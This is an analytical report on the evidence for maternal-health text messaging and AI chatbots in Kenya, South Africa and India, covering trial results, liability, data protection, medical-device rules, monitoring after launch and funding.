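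Suppose 30 of 100 women have a danger sign and 15 of them seek care, so 15% of all the women seek care for a danger sign. If PROMPTS persuaded 20 of the 30 to go, that figure would rise to 20%. If it also helped some women avoid complications, so that only 21 had a danger sign and 14 of them sought care, the figure would fall to 14%, even though the women were healthier and more likely to seek care when they needed it. A later trial should report the share of women with a danger sign who sought care, and how soon they went.

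### How far to trust the results

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The effects shown are adjusted for differences between the women and between the facilities, such as age, schooling and county. Adjusting is a reasonable way to reduce noise, and it hardly changed the size of the effects. But without it, only the effects on knowledge and newborn care remained significant after correction for testing six areas. The rise in postnatal visits was also exploratory, because the researchers hadn't registered that measure in advance.

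All the outcomes are women's own reports. A mother who has received texts telling her to sing to her baby knows what the interviewer hopes to hear, so some of the reported improvement may reflect a change in what mothers say rather than what they do. This is less of a problem for the knowledge questions, because they test what mothers know.

The researchers completed the interview after birth with 90% of eligible women, and the rate was similar in both groups. The interview in pregnancy covered only 3,399 women, or 55% of those recruited, mostly because the others were already too far along or gave birth before the call. The missing interviews probably include many of the worst outcomes, because women who died could not be interviewed and women who lost a baby could decline or answer fewer questions. The trial was also too small to detect an effect on deaths.

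Nurses at the PROMPTS facilities also received training. The researchers think this is unlikely to have affected these results, because the training dealt mainly with emergencies during childbirth and 97% of the women gave birth before its rollout was complete. Some nurses may have finished the training sooner, so it could have had a small effect on postnatal care.

### What the women in the trial received

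Women in the trial got 10 to 40 scheduled texts a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month after the birth, and they could also write to the helpdesk. The researchers report that software answers 86% of messages, but this figure describes PROMPTS in general and does not come from the trial.

Staff wrote the automated replies in advance. The sorting model that Zhang and colleagues describe came into use only in June 2022, when most of the trial was over, and UlizaLlama came later. The trial is therefore evidence about scheduled messages, prewritten answers and a staffed helpdesk. It can't show whether women do better or worse when a language model writes the reply.

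The trial also doesn't separate the effects of the scheduled messages from those of the helpdesk. Most of the improvements were in things the messages specifically mentioned, while the share of women offered cervical screening, which the messages didn't mention, stayed the same. About a quarter of enrolled women appear never to write back, according to Jacaranda's records. If the scheduled messages produced most of the benefit, a better model for answering questions would add little. Testing this would take three groups of women: one with no service, one with messages only, and one with messages and a chatbot.

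### Where MomConnect's figures come from

MomConnect's operator makes larger claims for the South African service. In its prize entry, published by ITU, the operator cites "RCT-level evidence" of 96% antenatal attendance, 91% immunisation and a 9–13% increase in breastfeeding among first-time and young mothers. There was a randomised controlled trial (RCT), but it didn't test what the entry implies.

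In that trial, IDinsight's *MomConnect - Quality-Based Messaging RCT* (2024), the MomConnect platform randomly assigned women to receive the standard appointment reminders, health information matched to their stage of pregnancy (by WhatsApp or text message), or that information plus a menu to browse. IDinsight writes that it can't draw any conclusion about the effect of MomConnect itself, because every participant used it.

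| Claim | Where the figure comes from | What it is compared with | Randomised comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% made at least four antenatal visits | Users surveyed in IDinsight's trial | 76% in a 2016 national survey | No |
| 91% of babies had their vaccines | Users who got standard reminders in the same trial | National average of 86% | No |
| Breastfeeding rose by 9–13% | Probably a 2022 evaluation | Not stated | Not stated |

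The women in IDinsight's survey differ from the average South African mother in ways that have nothing to do with the messages. They had already gone to a clinic, owned a phone that could run WhatsApp and agreed to join, and 63.7% of those selected answered the final survey. For selection alone to turn 76% into 96%, women who make four visits would have to be 7.6 times as likely as other women to end up in the survey:

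(96 / 4) / (76 / 24) = 7.6

That would be very strong selection, but attendance may also have risen since 2016. If the national figure is now 88%, the factor falls to 3.3. MomConnect may well have contributed to the 96%, but these figures don't show how much.

MomConnect's apparent advantage in immunisation could be anywhere from one to 17 percentage points, depending on which figures are compared. The 91% is for one group in the trial. The South African National Department of Health gives 89%, presumably for all the groups together, and compares it with 74–78% for single vaccines in its own monitoring data. IDinsight's closest comparison was 88% for a single vaccine in the 2016 survey.

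The department credits the breastfeeding claim to a different source, a 2022 evaluation by Christofides, Weiner and Malatji that its page still lists as forthcoming. The page reports increases of 17% among first-time mothers and 10% among young mothers, not 9–13%, and doesn't explain the study's design. The result for young mothers has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Both results are for subgroups, and a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find an increase in some of them by chance.

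Claims about family planning vary even more. The department reports a 6% increase among women with earlier pregnancies, while the operator's *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* mentions a 70% "boost" without stating what the 70% is compared with.

### What IDinsight's trial did find

In the randomised comparisons in IDinsight's trial, the type of message made no significant difference to whether women attended at least eight antenatal visits, and IDinsight could rule out effects of more than five percentage points in either direction. Full immunisation was three percentage points lower among women who got the information plus the menu than among those who got the standard reminders, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

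Stage-matched information improved a score for healthy behaviour by about 0.1 standard deviations, but the effect was only weakly significant. Women who got the information by WhatsApp scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on knowledge than those who got a shorter version by text message. IDinsight made a "soft" recommendation that the WhatsApp version become the new default. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, paid for the study.

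An older South African study, *Evaluating the effect of maternal mHealth text messages* (Coleman and colleagues, 2020), compared 87 mothers in Johannesburg who got twice-weekly texts with 90 who got none. The odds of making at least four antenatal visits were 3.2 times as high with the texts, which would raise attendance from 50% to 76%. IDinsight describes the study as a randomised trial, but Coleman and colleagues call it a cohort study, so the women who received texts may have been more motivated from the start. In the much larger PROMPTS trial, the odds of making four visits were only about 1.3 times as high.

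### AI Consult: a test with clinicians

The trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi tested a language model and followed patients' health. But the model advised clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, and patients never saw its advice. In the version tested, GPT-4o automatically checked the record as the clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

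The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A treatment failure meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing who had used the model.

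Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the model. The two results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the model and 24 saw one without.

Overall failure rates can make a helpful model look harmful if it is used more often where patients are sicker. Suppose the model lowers failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients, and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If the first clinic has 80% of the patients treated with the model but only 20% of those treated without it, the overall failure rates are 2.6% with the model and 1.6% without, even though the model helped at both clinics. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this problem.

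Even the adjusted result was not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1. The model's effect could have been anything from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial also found no sign of harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the model, but these are too few events to rule out a rare danger. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

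The model's advice was usually good, but clinicians often didn't follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases, a problem that a more accurate model wouldn't fix by itself.

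Clinicians with the model wrote better notes. They also spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. The saving comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, and it leaves out software and staff costs.

Penda is a private urban network that already audits its clinicians' work. The model might help more in a public clinic where nobody checks the notes, or less if the clinic lacks the tests and drugs the model recommends. The trial also excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed emergency stabilisation, so it provides little evidence about the women who use MomConnect or PROMPTS.

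### Kano: another test with health workers

The better notes at Penda don't prove that patients got better care. In Kano, Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that academic doctors who read only the notes were more impressed by a model's feedback than physicians who had met the patients were.

For the same 59 patients, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the model's feedback according to the academic doctors, but by only four points according to the physicians who had met the patients. The four-point drop was not significant. These patients weren't typical, because the researchers chose cases with large potential harms or large changes in the physician's rating.

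In the main sample, the physicians found an error in 64% of the health workers' original plans. The model's feedback cut the share of plans lacking a needed drug from about 38% to 36%, and the share lacking care instructions from 41% to 39%. It had no effect on missing diagnoses.

After the feedback, health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients, up from 9.1%, but this brought little benefit. The extra tests mostly went to patients who didn't have anaemia. Among all patients tested in the study, the share who had anaemia but for whom health workers had not ordered a test barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%.

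The health workers nonetheless reported in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. A ministry that surveyed only its staff would have judged the tool a success. The study can't show whether patients' health changed, because the physicians treated everyone themselves and the health workers' plans were never carried out.

### A review with no health outcomes

Most research on chatbots for mothers, too, has measured satisfaction. In *Designing conversational intelligence*, Rasoli, Ebrahimisadrabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies and concluded that the evidence strongly supports bringing such chatbots into routine antenatal care quickly, but their table of the studies doesn't support that conclusion.

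| What the study mainly did | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Measured users' opinions or use of the chatbot | 10 |
| Tested the software or the quality of its answers | 3 |
| Asked women and midwives what they needed | 1 |
| Described a design without an evaluation | 1 |
| Measured an effect on health | 0 |

Most of the studies were small. One involved five pregnant women and another 15 people. The review reports more than 12,000 participants, but the numbers in its table add up to about 8,300. Nearly 7,900 of these come from two outreach programmes at one American hospital, which counted everyone invited to use a chatbot.

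The review's summary also reports that chatbots detect pregnancy complications accurately, and according to its introduction, they increase postpartum visits by 20–30%. Neither result is among the outcomes in the table. Its only accuracy percentage is 50%, for the language-processing model in an Indonesian app that offers pregnant women online consultations.

Many of the chatbots were not language models. Some matched patterns or followed fixed rules, but the table labels several of these "LLM/GPT". The summary states that "LLM/GPT-powered chatbots outperformed LLM/GPT systems", which makes sense only if the second "LLM/GPT" originally read "rule-based" or something similar. In the one study that directly compared rule-based and generative chatbots, the rule-based one did best, and the generative one, GPT-2, often gave confusing or nonsensical replies. GPT-2 is far too old for this result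 to count against current models.

### Trials of public chatbots, and of deaths

Randomised trials of chatbots built on current language models have begun to appear, mostly in China. One trial, with 2,113 people, measured health awareness, and another, with 6,360, compares a model with a search engine for diagnosis and triage. The Penda researchers cite a 2026 trial by Tao and colleagues of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. In India, the team behind MATRI has ethical approval for a trial. None of these is known to have shown that a public chatbot improves health in a low-resource setting.

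Deaths are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare, even where death rates are high. Southern and eastern Africa had 23.8 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births in 2019, according to *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes*. At that rate, a trial would need about 14,500 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in newborn deaths, and more if it assigned whole clinics instead of individual women. The PROMPTS researchers interviewed about 2,750 women in each group after they gave birth.

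*Effectiveness of SMS-based interventions in enhancing antenatal care in developing countries* reports that in a trial by Lund and colleagues, the odds of a baby dying around the time of birth were half as high with a text-message programme as without one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.27 to 0.93, so the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 73%.

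Mobile WACh NEO, a Kenyan trial described in *Proceedings of the 2023 International Maternal Newborn Health Conference* (2024), tested whether texting with nurses reduces newborn deaths. It enrolled 5,020 women, enough to detect a reduction of about 45%. Researchers have also compared women in the trial by how much they texted, but that comparison isn't randomised. A mother may text more because she is conscientious or because her baby is ill.

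*Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* describes a newer trial that compares newborn deaths among 7,200 women at 20 sites in Kisumu County, Kenya. Half the sites add automated texts about danger signs and let mothers text a community health worker. No language model writes the replies. Even this trial could detect only a reduction in deaths of nearly 40% or more, and assigning whole sites rather than individual women probably makes it less reliable at detecting even that.

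A ministry with a smaller budget could study women who are more likely to miss antenatal care. Almost a quarter of pregnant adolescents in South Africa don't make four antenatal visits, according to *A Tailored mHealth Intervention for Improving Antenatal Care Seeking*, which reports a pilot randomised trial of messages designed for them. The ministry could also check clinic records rather than rely on women's memories.

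The cheapest time to test a service is when it expands. IDinsight recommended evaluating MomConnect as a whole in a new country, where there are still women who don't use it, and its operator planned a Nigerian version for 2026. If clinics there joined in random order, those still waiting could serve as the comparison group, and no clinic would go without the service permanently.

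## Responsibility, privacy and funding

Suppose a ministry's chatbot tells a woman with a headache and a swollen face to rest, and she stays at home and has a seizure that night. Four organisations helped produce the reply, and each can blame another for it.

| Organisation | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Approved the content and gave the service its name | It relied on the operator, and the service offered only information |
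| Non-profit operator | Set up the software, the urgency check and the helpdesk | It ran the service as the ministry had approved it |
| Model company | Trained the model that wrote or selected the reply | Its terms leave medical use to the customer |
| Messaging company | Delivered the message | It had no influence on the content |

The ministry and the operator bear the most responsibility, because they decided which questions the chatbot may answer and how many emergencies it may miss. The company that developed the model is harder to hold responsible, especially if the ministry runs an open-weight model itself, because the company then never receives users' questions.

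A case against any of them would be hard to win. In a negligence claim, the family has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this probably caused the harm. The ministry can reply that the woman would have stayed at home anyway. That reply will often succeed in a remote district, where few women would have travelled without advice. Families would therefore find it hardest to get compensation in the places that need the service most. Some legal scholars in South Africa want compulsory insurance and strict liability for medical AI, which would spare patients from proving fault.

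When a chatbot is built for health workers, the blame for bad advice may fall on the worker who followed it. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that works with African health ministries, cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries. Four in five already used AI tools in their daily work, and half had received no training in them or only very brief training. It would be unfair to hold workers with so little training responsible for missing a model's mistake.

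### What the government's name changes

People have good reason to rely on advice that carries a government's name. A nurse at a public clinic may have signed them up and told them to write if they had questions. A welcome message saying that the service "does not replace a doctor" is then a weak defence, particularly if the nearest doctor is four hours away.

A ministry that puts its name on a chatbot will find it harder to blame a contractor for the service's mistakes. South Africa's health department already owns MomConnect and will also operate it once Reach Digital Health has handed over the technology. Before such a handover, the contract should specify who reviews the answers, who pays compensation and who can switch the service off at night.

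Data protection law assigns responsibility more clearly than medical law does. The *Guidance Note on Processing of Health Data* (2024), from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), defines a controller as whoever decides the purpose and means of processing, alone or with others. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. A ministry would normally be the controller and its operator a processor, but a non-profit that designed the service and decides what to store may well be a joint controller. These roles determine who is responsible for a data leak, but not who is responsible for bad advice.

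### Health data in South Africa, Kenya and India

South Africa's general privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), covers health data. In March 2026, the Information Regulator added binding rules for insurers, medical schemes, pension funds, employers and similar bodies. The *Regulations under Section 112(2)(c) of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2026) don't name clinics or the health department, so MomConnect probably remains under POPIA alone.

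POPIA allows personal data to leave the country only under certain conditions, such as the person's consent or a contract that adequately protects the data. Some transfers of health data also need the regulator's prior permission, a requirement the new regulations don't address, according to IT-Online. The final regulations also dropped draft provisions on how long to keep records. The maximum administrative fine is 10 million rand (somewhat over US$500,000), and some breaches of confidentiality can bring up to 12 months in prison, according to Fasken's *Health Data Under the Microscope* (2026).

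Kenya has the most detailed rules of the three. Its *Data Protection Act* classes health status as sensitive data. The *Digital Health Act* (2023) requires healthcare providers to have consent to process such data and allows only licensed providers and facilities to offer e-health services. A non-profit helpdesk staffed by nurses would probably need a licence or have to work under a licensed facility.

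Since April 2025, Kenya Gazette's *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (2025) has also barred Kenyan health facilities from using digital health tools that the Digital Health Agency has not certified. The applicant submits a data protection assessment and a cybersecurity report, the Agency tests the software, and a certificate lasts two years. The criteria cover functions, data quality, reporting, security and data exchange with other systems. They do not mention the accuracy of medical answers, so a certificate is weak evidence that a tool's answers are right.

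These rules may have a gap, because they define healthcare services as care that professionals deliver. A nurse's reply from the helpdesk clearly fits that definition, but an automatic reply may not. A ministry would be unwise to rely on this gap, because Kenya's data commissioner is an active regulator. It has handled over 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026).

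India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital personal data in general and has no separate category for health data. Under the timetable the government set in November 2025, most of the Act's duties start in May 2027, after the launch of Ayushman Sarathi and Nalam AI.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

All three countries define a medical device to include software that its maker intends for a purpose such as diagnosis, prevention or treatment. India has the clearest explanation of how this applies to software that gives advice, in the *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) from CDSCO, the national drug and device regulator. The document excludes appointment and insurance software, purely educational software, and wellness apps that make no reference to disease. Ayushman Sarathi and Nalam AI's booking service should therefore fall outside the rules.

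India sorts medical devices into four risk classes, from A (low) to D (high). The class of standalone software depends on how important its information is and how serious the condition is. A symptom checker would fall within these classes.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care, for example by triage | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

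A chatbot that sorts women with possible pre-eclampsia from women with ordinary headaches performs triage for a critical condition, which puts it in class C. If it only described the treatments for a serious condition, it would be in class A. But the regulator may treat a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional help, so the same chatbot could be in class A for nurses and class B for mothers using it on their own.

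A disclaimer in the fine print won't keep a chatbot out of these classes, because CDSCO judges intended purpose partly from promotional material. A minister who launches an information service as a "doctor in your pocket" may cause it to be classed as a medical device.

Kenya's position is less settled. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates devices, published a guideline on medical software in April 2026, according to *New rules set for health apps, medical software* (The Star, 2026). The guideline applies stricter checks to riskier software and leaves out most exercise, sleep and diet apps. But *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the same guidance a draft. In May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the Board as drafting rules, in response to people asking chatbots for medical advice.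 An operator should ask the Board whether it needs approval.

In South Africa, a chatbot can legally count as a medical device without having to pass any check. The regulator, SAHPRA, had not begun to register medical devices by the autumn of 2025, although regulations from 2016 require it. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) quotes a diabetes advocate who had heard of life-threatening situations caused by inaccurate glucose monitors. If physical devices reach patients without a check, a chatbot will too. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which is a communication to industry and not a law, sets out what the regulator expects of AI devices, including clinical evidence and control of risks such as errors that grow as data change.

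### Duties to report harm

The deadlines for responding to data breaches are firmer than those for responding to bad advice. In Kenya, the controller of a digital health tool must tell the Digital Health Agency about a breach within 48 hours and report on the repair within another 72 hours. It must also notify the data commissioner within 72 hours, according to Recording Law's *Kenya Data Privacy Laws* (2026). South Africa requires notice of a breach as soon as reasonably possible.

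Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (2022) require whoever puts a device on the market to report serious incidents "in a timely manner". The duty covers donated devices, so a non-profit is not exempt if it gives its software away. County governments must report serious adverse events within 24 hours, but the rules define an adverse event as something that happens during treatment with a medicine, so the death of a woman whom a chatbot told to rest would not obviously qualify.

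India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 require licence holders to report an unexpected serious event within 15 days. Because the 15-day duty applies only to licence holders, it may never apply to a chatbot whose operator regards it as education. In South Africa, any such duty is hard to enforce on unregistered products.

| Country | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | POPIA; the 2026 health-data regulations, for insurers, employers and similar bodies | SAHPRA's communication on AI devices |
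| Kenya | Both data laws; certification of digital health tools; the 2022 rules on reporting device incidents | The data commissioner's guidance note; the 2026 software guideline, until its status is clear |
| India | The 2017 device rules; the 2023 data law, as its duties take effect | CDSCO's 2026 guidance, which explains the existing rules |

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in images or sound as well as text, recommends that governments have a regulator assess models meant for health care. It also recommends that independent parties audit these models after release if they are used on a large scale. These recommendations aren't binding until countries write them into their own rules. With WHO's support, Ghana is reviewing its digital health strategy for 2023–2027 to include AI, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO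 and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Where one message goes

A single question can leave copies in at least five places.

| Place | What people there could see | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | The full text of an SMS; for WhatsApp, only that the phone used data | Keep diagnoses out of text messages |
| WhatsApp and the company that connects the ministry to it | Who wrote and when; the connecting company may also see the text | Limit storage and access by contract |
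| Chatbot server | The number, stage of pregnancy and every past question | Store numbers apart from messages, and delete old ones |
| Foreign model company | The question and any history sent with it | Remove names and numbers; forbid reuse by contract |
| Helpdesk | The whole conversation | Give each worker a separate login and record who opens what |

WhatsApp encrypts a message on its way from the phone, but someone has to decrypt it before the chatbot software can answer it. After that, the message's privacy depends on contracts and on the staff who hold the passwords.

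Removing the phone number doesn't make a message anonymous. A message such as "I teach at the primary school in our village and I started HIV treatment last week" identifies the writer to anyone who knows the village. The software may also send one question to several outside services. If the teacher later asks the ministry to delete her messages, staff have to find every copy, including any in a spreadsheet that a reviewer downloaded to check the answers.

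Kenya may prohibit some of these transfers. ODPC's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021* (2021) require certain kinds of processing to take place in the country. An official at the Pharmacy and Poisons Board told The Star that software developers must show that they store data in Kenya and don't share it with third parties. If the Board applied this literally to chatbots, a service could hardly use a foreign model, and the ministry would have to pay to host its own.

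### Shared phones, pregnancy and HIV

The person most likely to read a woman's messages is someone in her own home. Some users share a phone, and others have enrolled with a relative's number. Encryption and contracts do not prevent a husband from reading messages that appear on his phone.

HIV is the hardest case, because a single word in a message can reveal that a mother has it. A reminder to give a baby nevirapine can do this, since health workers give the drug to babies whose mothers have HIV. "Remember your baby's medicine" is more private, but a mother with two medicines in the house may give the wrong one. A service can ask at enrolment whether anyone else reads the phone, send neutral reminders if so, and give details only after she enters a code. It should never be the first to mention HIV.

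Despite these risks, some people will tell a chatbot things they would not tell a nurse. Audere, a non-profit, offers an AI "self-care companion" for HIV and sexual health in Southern Africa. At a meeting hosted by South Africa's health department in March 2026, researchers presented work on young women's trust in such tools, and participants asked for clear accountability, according to the University of Cape Town's *Experts spotlight opportunities and risks of AI in South Africa's health system* (2026).

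A pregnancy can also be secret, and it can end early. A woman who has miscarried should be able to stop weekly texts about her baby's growth by sending one short word, such as "STOP", without having to explain the miscarriage to a helpdesk.

### Consent at the clinic

A patient may not feel free to refuse when a nurse enrols her in a chatbot service. She may have waited for hours, the nurse may be about to examine her, and the enrolment form may be one of several. Bowmans, a South African law firm, reports that South Africa's guidelines for health professionals protect patients who decline the use of AI from being disadvantaged or refused care. The nurse should tell the patient about this protection before asking her to enrol.

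A yes to appointment reminders isn't a yes to everything else. A clinic should ask separately whether the service may:

- send her messages
- store her questions
- pass them to a company abroad
- use them to train a model

Asking four questions takes longer than asking one, and some women will refuse the last two. The service should still work for them, perhaps with approved answers only. When women are asked on the spot, as Jacaranda now does in Makueni, fewer drop out before consenting, but this is also where they are least likely to say no. A confirmation message a few days later, with an easy way to opt out, would restore some of their freedom to refuse. KELIN (2026), a Kenyan health-rights organisation, has written a plain guide to patients' rights under the two data laws, which clinics could use to explain the choice.

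Kenya's Digital Health Act requires a parent's or guardian's consent when an e-health service involves a minor. A pregnant 16-year-old who hasn't told her parents would have to tell them before she could ask a question. A service that follows the rule therefore loses some of the girls who most need advice. The health ministry could ask parliament for an exception for pregnancy and sexual health.

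### Watching the service after launch

A ministry can't read every conversation, so it has to sample them. If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen replies and find none that is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. At 15,000 questions a day, that would be 150 harmful replies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 replies with none harmful. Clinicians should also read extra replies on bleeding, newborns and HIV, and in the smaller languages, but staff should count these separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

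Each error needs a log entry with the question, the reply, the model and guideline versions, any known harm, and the correction. Kenya's software guidance, as Ouma describes it, requires developers to be able to trace an output to the data and software version behind it. They must also send the regulator annual updates and, if the software keeps learning, have a way to return to an earlier version. CDSCO's guidance requires makers to monitor for declining performance and validate any change that could affect safety. For a chatbot, this means rerunning the full test set before a new model answers users and whenever a guideline changes.

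The ministry should decide in advance what would make it pause the chatbot. Suppose it tolerates a harmful-reply rate of 0.3%, or an average of three in a monthly sample of 1,000. At that rate, eight or more would appear by chance only about once in 80 months, so eight is a reasonable trigger for a pause. But if the true rate doubled to 0.6%, the sample would reach eight only about one month in four. Sampling is therefore slow to detect a gradual decline in quality, though it catches a collapse quickly. A single reply that could have killed someone would not reach the trigger by itself, so it needs its own rule, such as switching that topic to approved answers within the hour.

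Women will keep writing after a tool is stopped, so the software should fall back on approved answers and the helpdesk, and tell users that it has done so. Last Mile Health lists pausing to review flawed tools among its principles. HEP Assist, the Ethiopian service it built with the health ministry, adds a clinical supervisor as a further safeguard. Community health workers phone the supervisor, who consults the AI tool and talks them through the case. By March 2026 the service had handled over 6,700 consultations, 90% of which it counts as resolved. That figure shows how often callers got an answer but doesn't measure whether the answers were right. In the next version, health workers will use the tool directly, without the supervisor, which makes sampling more important.

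Researchers or the operators themselves revealed most of the failures described so far, such as the unsafe answers in Nepal and the long waits at MomConnect's helpdesk. Such reports depend on someone choosing to investigate and publish. A public log of serious errors, with names removed, would let ministries learn from each other's mistakes. It would also embarrass the first ministry to publish one, so a regulator may have to require it of everyone.

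### What 38 cents pays for

MomConnect costs about $0.38 per user per year to maintain, according to its prize entry. The entry doesn't define "user", so the annual total could be about $106,000, based on the 280,000 people active in a month, or about $380,000, based on everyone enrolled at one time, perhaps a million women.

Either total is tiny for a national health service, partly because it covers only maintenance. According to ITU's page, private donors fill funding gaps and pay for technology upgrades. The figure presumably also leaves out the original development and the time nurses spend enrolling women. If a nurse costs $6 an hour, a four-minute enrolment costs 40 cents, more than a year of maintenance per user. It isn't clear whether the figure includes the helpdesk. At an assumed $10,000 per worker, $106,000 would pay for ten workers and little else. WhatsApp costs may also rise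 after 2027, when Meta's exemption for public health services is due to end.

At a meeting during the 2026 World Health Assembly, Living Goods and CARE, two organisations that support community health programmes, warned that donors often fund pilots, but lasting services also need money for maintenance, training, cloud services and oversight. Nkosi (2026) reports their recommendations in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*. This matters now because foreign health funding is shrinking, and funding for a chatbot is easier to cut than funding for HIV drugs.

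South Africa plans to avoid this by moving MomConnect's funding to its national treasury. The prize entry gives no end date for the handover, only that it will happen "eventually". Tax money should be steadier than grants, but the treasury would also have to pay for the upgrades that donors now fund, and the department would need engineers, whom technology companies can usually pay more. A budget based on 38 cents per user would keep the service running, but its software would slowly go out of date.

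### Staff or software

Living Goods and CARE also argue that in many places better supervision, reliable supplies of medicine and investment in staff would achieve more than AI. Their argument is strongest against expensive pilots such as Horizon 1000, whose average of $50,000 per clinic would pay a nurse for ten years at an assumed salary of $5,000 a year. It is weaker against a service as cheap as MomConnect, whose maintenance budget would pay for about 20 such nurses in a country of more than 60 million people.

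The usual reply is that there is nobody to hire. Cullinan reports that Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, said in January 2026 that AI may meet less resistance in poorer countries because "it's compensating for the fact that those people don't exist". His best example is tuberculosis screening in refugee camps in Chad, where software reads X-rays because there are no radiologists. The example is convincing, even though Sands is defending his own organization's decision to put $170 million into such screening over four years.

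It doesn't apply to every job, because Africa also has many trained health workers without work. When a nurse is unemployed because the ministry can't pay her, money for software could in principle have gone to her salary. In practice it often couldn't, because part of Horizon 1000's funding comes as technology and technical support, which a ministry can't use to pay wages, and grants that end in 2028 are a poor basis for permanent posts.

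A ministry spending its own money can choose between a chatbot and other health needs. Sands himself warned that many African clinics lack an internet connection and some lack power. A clinic without electricity should get a solar panel and a vaccine fridge before a chatbot. Where clinics work but women arrive too late, a messaging service at 38 cents a year, or even several times that, is a reasonable purchase if the budget also covers people to answer when the software can't.
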